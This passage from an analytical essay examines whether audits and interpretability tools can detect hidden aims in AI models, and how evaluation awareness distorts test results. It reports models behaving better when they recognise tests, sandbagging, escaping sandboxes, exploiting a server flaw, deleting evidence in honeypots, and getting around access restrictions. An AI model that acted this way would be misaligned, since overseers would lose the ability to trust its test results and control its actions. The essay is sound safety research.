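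The audit has roughly halved the risk. An internal method that finds 40 per cent of hidden aims could reduce it further. If its failures are independent of the first method's, both methods miss an aim 25 per cent of the time (0.42 × 0.60), and two clean results lower the probability of a hidden aim to 2.7 per cent. But if the internal method finds only aims that the outside method also finds, the probability remains 4.5 per cent.

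Nanda's case for several layers therefore depends on the layers missing different things. Average success rates don't show whether they do. In AuditBench, internal tools exposed the bias against regulation, but so did outside methods. An internal tool with a low average success rate could still be worth using if it found the aims that every other method missed.

Some replies to Nanda were more hopeful about interpretability. One commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another answered that existing explanations account for at most 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of models that researchers have tried to explain. Other critics thought Nanda relied too much on written reasoning, since future models may reason in a form that people can't read. Someone who wants to convince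 others that a model is deceptive may need behavioural evidence anyway.

By December 2025, Nanda's team had turned from trying to understand models completely to work it could test on concrete tasks, as he explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. This makes sense if interpretability is one layer among several, because researchers can then ask what a tool adds without first explaining the whole network.

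### From planted behaviour to behaviour that arises by itself

Internal tools have done less well on behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to find unexpected behaviour in models' responses, mostly to real users' prompts. The agent then changed the prompts to investigate the causes. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 responses when two of the code's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

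The researchers then asked another AI model to predict whether a change to a prompt would alter the behaviour. It saw the conversation and, in some conditions, could use one of three tools for reading activations. None of the tools improved its predictions, although tools of the same kinds had helped in earlier games with planted behaviour. The tools' outputs nearly always included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely a statement that one caused the other. One tool describes activations in free text, and its descriptions made the causal link explicit for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that had an effect.

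The experiment excluded methods that change activations, because a predictor that could intervene might come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The result is therefore evidence against inferring causes from internal readings, but not against testing causes with internal interventions.

Developers use such readings in system cards, the reports they publish about new models. In the blog post accompanying their paper, Karvonen and colleagues give two examples of claims from recent cards. One is that a model regarded getting around its permissions as "a legitimate strategy", and the other is that a model knew its clean-up code was hiding misconduct. The first is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed its permissions had it considered this illegitimate, and an activation reading doesn't establish that causal claim. Researchers could test it by telling the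 model plainly that the bypass is forbidden, though this might change more than the model's belief about legitimacy. The second claim may concern something the model recognized after the act, which is different from an intention to deceive.

Karvonen and colleagues, who include Anthropic researchers, say most case studies in system cards don't compare internal readings with what someone could learn from the transcript alone. Readers therefore can't tell how much the internal evidence added. Karvonen and colleagues still think the tools are valuable, especially when they unexpectedly point to something like concealment, but would treat causal claims based on the tools' outputs as only "suggestive evidence".

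The behaviours in this experiment were mostly simple mistakes and odd choices. A plan to deceive might have a clearer internal representation, so the tools could be better at finding one. A reply to Nanda gives another reason why experiments with planted aims may understate the value of internal evidence: companies put much more effort into making a commercial model sound friendly than researchers put into training a test model to hide something. The outputs of commercial models may therefore be less revealing, which would make internal evidence relatively more useful.

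Planted aims may also be easier to find than aims that develop during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model's activity, whereas an aim from ordinary training may be more diffuse. The earlier draft by Cywiński and colleagues shows how large this distortion can be. Planting may help outside methods too. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), auditors using outside methods did better on models that stated their planted bias more readily (a correlation of 0.79). But Taylor's team trained its models specifically to defeat the auditors, which may have made them harder to catch than models that learn to sandbag by accident.

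IARC faces the same problem when it extrapolates from rats to people. To learn whether a tool that finds planted aims will also find naturally arising ones, researchers need examples of naturally arising aims, which they can recognise only if some other method has already found them. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem because the behaviour they studied was visible and they could test its causes by changing the prompt. They could not have done this for an aim that had never been visible in a model's behaviour.

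## Models that recognise a test, and whether good test results carry over to use

An audit is useful only if a model acts in it roughly as it does elsewhere. Many language models can now tell tests from ordinary use, an ability called evaluation awareness. A model may therefore behave well in a test because it has recognised the test. Apollo Research, an outside group that examined Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic withheld the full results of some tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. The company does not trust those results to represent the model's behaviour in real extreme situations, according to a passage quoted by Simon Willison.

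More tests of the same kind would not solve this problem. To judge whether the results carry over to real use, researchers need to know something about why the model behaves well, much as toxicologists need to know something about how a substance acts in the body before they apply results from rats to people.

### Reweighting a test result

In one possible causal graph, the setting (test or real use) affects recognition (whether the model takes the situation for a test), and recognition affects misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the cases it takes for tests and 10 per cent of the others. Suppose also that it recognises 80 per cent of tests and mistakes 5 per cent of real cases for tests.

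| | Share taken for tests | Overall rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 80% | 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 10 = 2.8% |
| Real use | 5% | 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 10 = 9.55% |

The model misbehaves more than three times as often in real use as in testing, though it responds the same way to each kind of case. In most real conversations the model has little opportunity for serious misbehaviour, so the 9.55 per cent applies only to situations like those tested.

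This is an instance of a formula for carrying results to a new setting, which Pearl and Bareinboim derive in *External Validity* (2015). With x for the situation, z for whether the model takes it for a test, y for misbehaviour, and a star for real use:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z | x), summing over the values of z

The first factor comes from tests and the second from real use. The weights depend on x because some situations look more like tests than others. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) discusses a graph that requires such conditional weights, estimated in the new setting.

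The formula requires that the model misbehave as often in tests as in real use, both among cases it takes for tests and among cases it doesn't. This fails if the setting affects behaviour other than through recognition, for example because real tasks last longer. It also fails if something unmeasured affects both recognition and misbehaviour. Recognition is then a collider, like birth weight, and comparing tests with real use among cases the model doesn't take for tests is biased in the same way as comparing small babies.

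For example, suppose half of all situations offer a crude temptation and half a subtle one. When the model doesn't suspect a test, it gives in to 16 per cent of crude temptations and 4 per cent of subtle ones, or 10 per cent on average. But crude temptations also make tests easier to recognise, so the model recognises 95 per cent of crude tests and only 65 per cent of subtle ones. Most of the unrecognised tests are therefore subtle, and the model misbehaves in 5.5 per cent of them. A researcher who put 5.5 per cent into the formula would predict a rate of 5.3 per cent in real use instead of 9.55. Switching recognition off in every test would give the correct 10 per cent, which is one reason to intervene inside the model.

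Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may misbehave in a test because it recognises that simulated actions have no consequences. The test result would then make the model's behaviour look worse than it is in use.

### How recognition has changed across models

Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 records of tests and real use and asked which were which. They scored each model by the probability that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real case, so guessing scores 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each company, the newest model scored highest. Between the oldest and newest models tested, scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic, from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google and from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI. Anthropic's oldest model was from its small Haiku line and its newest from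 its large Opus line, so size may explain some of Anthropic's increase.

These scores measure how well models recognise a test when asked, not how often they do so unprompted or act on it. Evidence about unprompted recognition is less uniform, but it also suggests an increase. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. They also report that remarks about being evaluated rose from 20 to 80 per cent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic found such remarks significantly more common in Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, than in its earlier models, though with only modest effects on behaviour.

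Developers can't easily prevent this by removing remarks about being tested from training data. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo describes a short training run in which such remarks became more frequent even though his team had first filtered out examples that mentioned being tested.

A model's responses are also a poor guide to which tests it recognises. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models with public weights. A simple probe of each model's activations could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones fairly well. But at least 94 per cent of each model's responses to 1,000 test prompts showed no sign of recognition, and the probe's readings barely predicted which responses did show it. Researchers therefore can't just sort tests by whether the responses show recognition and put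 the two rates into the formula.

### Suppressing recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes an attempt to switch off the model's recognition of tests. The researchers used 100 invented scenarios called honeypots, which tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model has been leaking a company's techniques to students and can delete the evidence before a compliance check. The unaltered model wrote that it seemed to be in a test in over 80 per cent of the honeypots, and it misbehaved in none of the 100. That left fewer than 20 cases in which it might not have recognised the test. Even 20 cases without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 14 per cent.

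The researchers then found 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent recognition of a test. Ten were features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts. For one pair, the researchers subtracted the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". They then steered the model, which means they pushed its activations away from one of these directions at a time while it worked.

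| Scenarios | Unaltered model said it was a test | Misbehaved, unaltered | Misbehaved, recognition suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 on sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, but only some of these suppressions made it misbehave. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features with equal force, and the model mentioned tests somewhat less often but never misbehaved. If each control covered all 100 honeypots, there were 1,000 runs without misbehaviour, so neither chance nor general disturbance is a good explanation for misbehaviour in eight or nine runs out of 100. The control is less informative about the prompt pairs, because the researchers did not match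 the pairs' strength to that of the features.

The sabotage result is much weaker. Even three failures in 50 steered runs, against none in 50 unsteered runs, could easily be due to chance. If steering had no effect, all three would fall in the steered group about one time in eight.

The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the honeypots without steering, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better even with recognition suppressed. An earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, saved during training, was more sensitive to steering and sometimes did worse than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic infers that only part of the improvement during training came from recognising tests, which fits these results well.

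The researchers also steered the model in 50 longer automated audits. Steering along several directions increased misbehaviour, and the strongest direction increased it clearly more than random features did. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios and did not pursue aims of its own. In one audit, it trained a system on users' data marked "Do Not Use" while acknowledging that this broke the rules.

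The researchers examined 1,000 ordinary responses from the earlier version to see whether the features matter without steering. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features' activity predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. So recognition can affect the model's behaviour, but these features explain little of why it behaves well in some runs and badly in others.

### Later experiments and the cards of late 2026

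Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes the company's finding that suppression led to "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour in Opus 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, summarises the results for Claude Mythos Preview, which cooperated more with people trying to misuse it but showed little change in deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Even under steering, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than the unaltered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

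For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic reported how often recognising a test seemed to influence the model. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed audit transcripts, and an AI judge scored how closely the internal readings connected recognition to a particular choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how recognition changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The objection is sound, because the judge inferred a causal connection from internal readings, and Karvonen and colleagues found that such readings helped little in predicting what a change to the prompt would do.

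The missing estimate matters because Mythos 5.2 did much better than its predecessor in a test of whether models break out of a sandbox, a closed computing environment. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran over 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and that a model could solve most of them only by escaping. The table shows the results beside the audit figures that cheema reports.

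| Model | Scenarios in which it used something outside the sandbox | Audits in which readings tied recognition to a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

Suppose that Mythos 5.2 never escapes when it recognises a test, and otherwise escapes as often as Mythos 5.1 did overall. For its escape rate to be 3.1 per cent, it would have to recognise 85 per cent of the scenarios as tests, and its behaviour in real use might hardly have improved. If it recognised only 43 per cent, the escape rate would be 12 per cent. Opus 5.5 escaped about as rarely as Mythos 5.2, although its audit figure was close to that of Mythos 5.1. Recognition therefore probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. However, the audits used different scenarios, and a sandbox with an obvious hole may be easier to recognise as a test.

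A behavioural experiment gives more reason for concern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the forum writer peralice tested Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. When peralice added a line to a honeypot's prompt saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the model's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. If this result is typical, the newer model is much more sensitive to being tested. But peralice calls the work very tentative and tested only this line, chosen as the most "telling" of the prompt changes in an earlier post. The model may also have taken the line as a hint that cheating was unwelcome.

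According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found a smaller effect. When reasoning models said they were in a test, this had little effect on what they did. That result and peralice's can both be right, since models differ and a remark by the model is not the same as information from the user.

### Interpreting a change, or no change

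If suppressing recognition makes a model misbehave and random changes of equal strength do not, recognition is a likely cause of its good behaviour. But the directions may also carry other information. One feature that Anthropic suppressed is labelled "rationalism and AI safety", and the model might use it to recall how an AI system ought to behave. Anthropic considers such mixing unlikely but can't rule it out. Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning. In the honeypot about leaked techniques, the steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual when the unsteered model misbehaves.

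Suppressing "fake or suspicious content" may also make the model more gullible in a test than it would be in real use, where it would still have the suspicion it needs to notice fraud or a harmful instruction. The steered model's tendency to go along with harmful instructions is what we would expect if this happened. The rate of 8–9 per cent may therefore overstate how often the model would misbehave in a real case that it didn't take for a test. It may also understate this if the model still partly recognised the tests.

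A result of no change is harder to interpret. In the financial-crimes scenarios, the model may have behaved well for reasons unrelated to recognition, or the researchers may have suppressed the wrong directions. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) suggests that evaluation awareness is several partly related phenomena, not a single property. If so, suppression could remove the representation that makes a model talk about tests but leave the one that affects its behaviour. Suppressing one representation may also have no effect because another produces the same behaviour, as with the duplicate routes for adding numbers.

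Suppose steering detects an effect of recognition 60 per cent of the time when there is one, and produces a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there isn't. A positive result then multiplies the odds of an effect by 12, but a negative result only reduces them to 42 per cent of their earlier value. Someone who started at even odds should be 92 per cent confident of an effect after a positive result, and still 30 per cent confident after a negative one.

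Researchers can find out how often steering detects a real effect by trying it on a model whose behaviour is known to depend on recognising tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then changed its activations so that it acted in a test as it did with real users. This shows that steering can work, but it may work less well on recognition that develops in ordinary training, for the same reasons that planted aims may be unusually easy to find.

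Anthropic points out that recognising a test could improve a model's behaviour without any plan to deceive, perhaps by reminding the model of its principles. The reweighting formula is the same whether or not the model intends to deceive. But a model that deliberately hides its aims could behave perfectly in every test it recognises and much worse elsewhere. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argues that if models often notice audits and can conceal their aims, we should not expect audits to catch them.

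### Realistic tests and monitoring real use

Developers can also make tests harder to recognise, which doesn't require access to a model's internals. In the invented example, if the model recognised only 40 per cent of the tests, it would misbehave in 6.4 per cent of them instead of 2.8 per cent. If it recognised 5 per cent, the same share as in real use, researchers could read the true rate directly from the tests.

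Anthropic now bases some test scenarios on transcripts of real work inside the company, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Igor Ivanov says he has made tests for scheming that models could not distinguish from real use. Such claims need checking against each new model. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) suggests that larger models rely less on a test's format and more on its context, so removing telltale formatting may not be enough to keep them from recognising a test.

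Another approach is to take a real conversation, delete the last response and have the new model write its own. Li and colleagues still found traces of the model that wrote the original conversation even after replacing the last nine messages. These traces affected whether judges thought a conversation was a test, so even real material can look artificial to a new model.

A model can't distinguish some tests from real use. A short question with no background, for example, could come from a tester or a customer. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Zvi argues that the model also improved on tests of this kind, so recognising tests can't be the main reason for its better results. This argument is strong for those tests and doesn't require interpretability. It doesn't extend to long tasks in which a model could do serious damage, because these contain many more clues about whether they are tests.

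Monitoring real use removes the need to carry results over from tests. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data or web access. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. They show that misbehaviour happens outside invented scenarios, but not how often.

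To estimate a rate, reviewers would have to check a large random sample of real tasks. If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 tasks, they would need to check about 300,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of including one example, and they would also have to recognise it. A model may also behave differently when it knows it is being monitored. Business Standard reports Anthropic's concern that its models may understand its oversight methods better than its researchers believe. Monitoring may also find a serious failure only after the damage has happened, so developers can't rely on monitoring to decide whether a model is safe to release.
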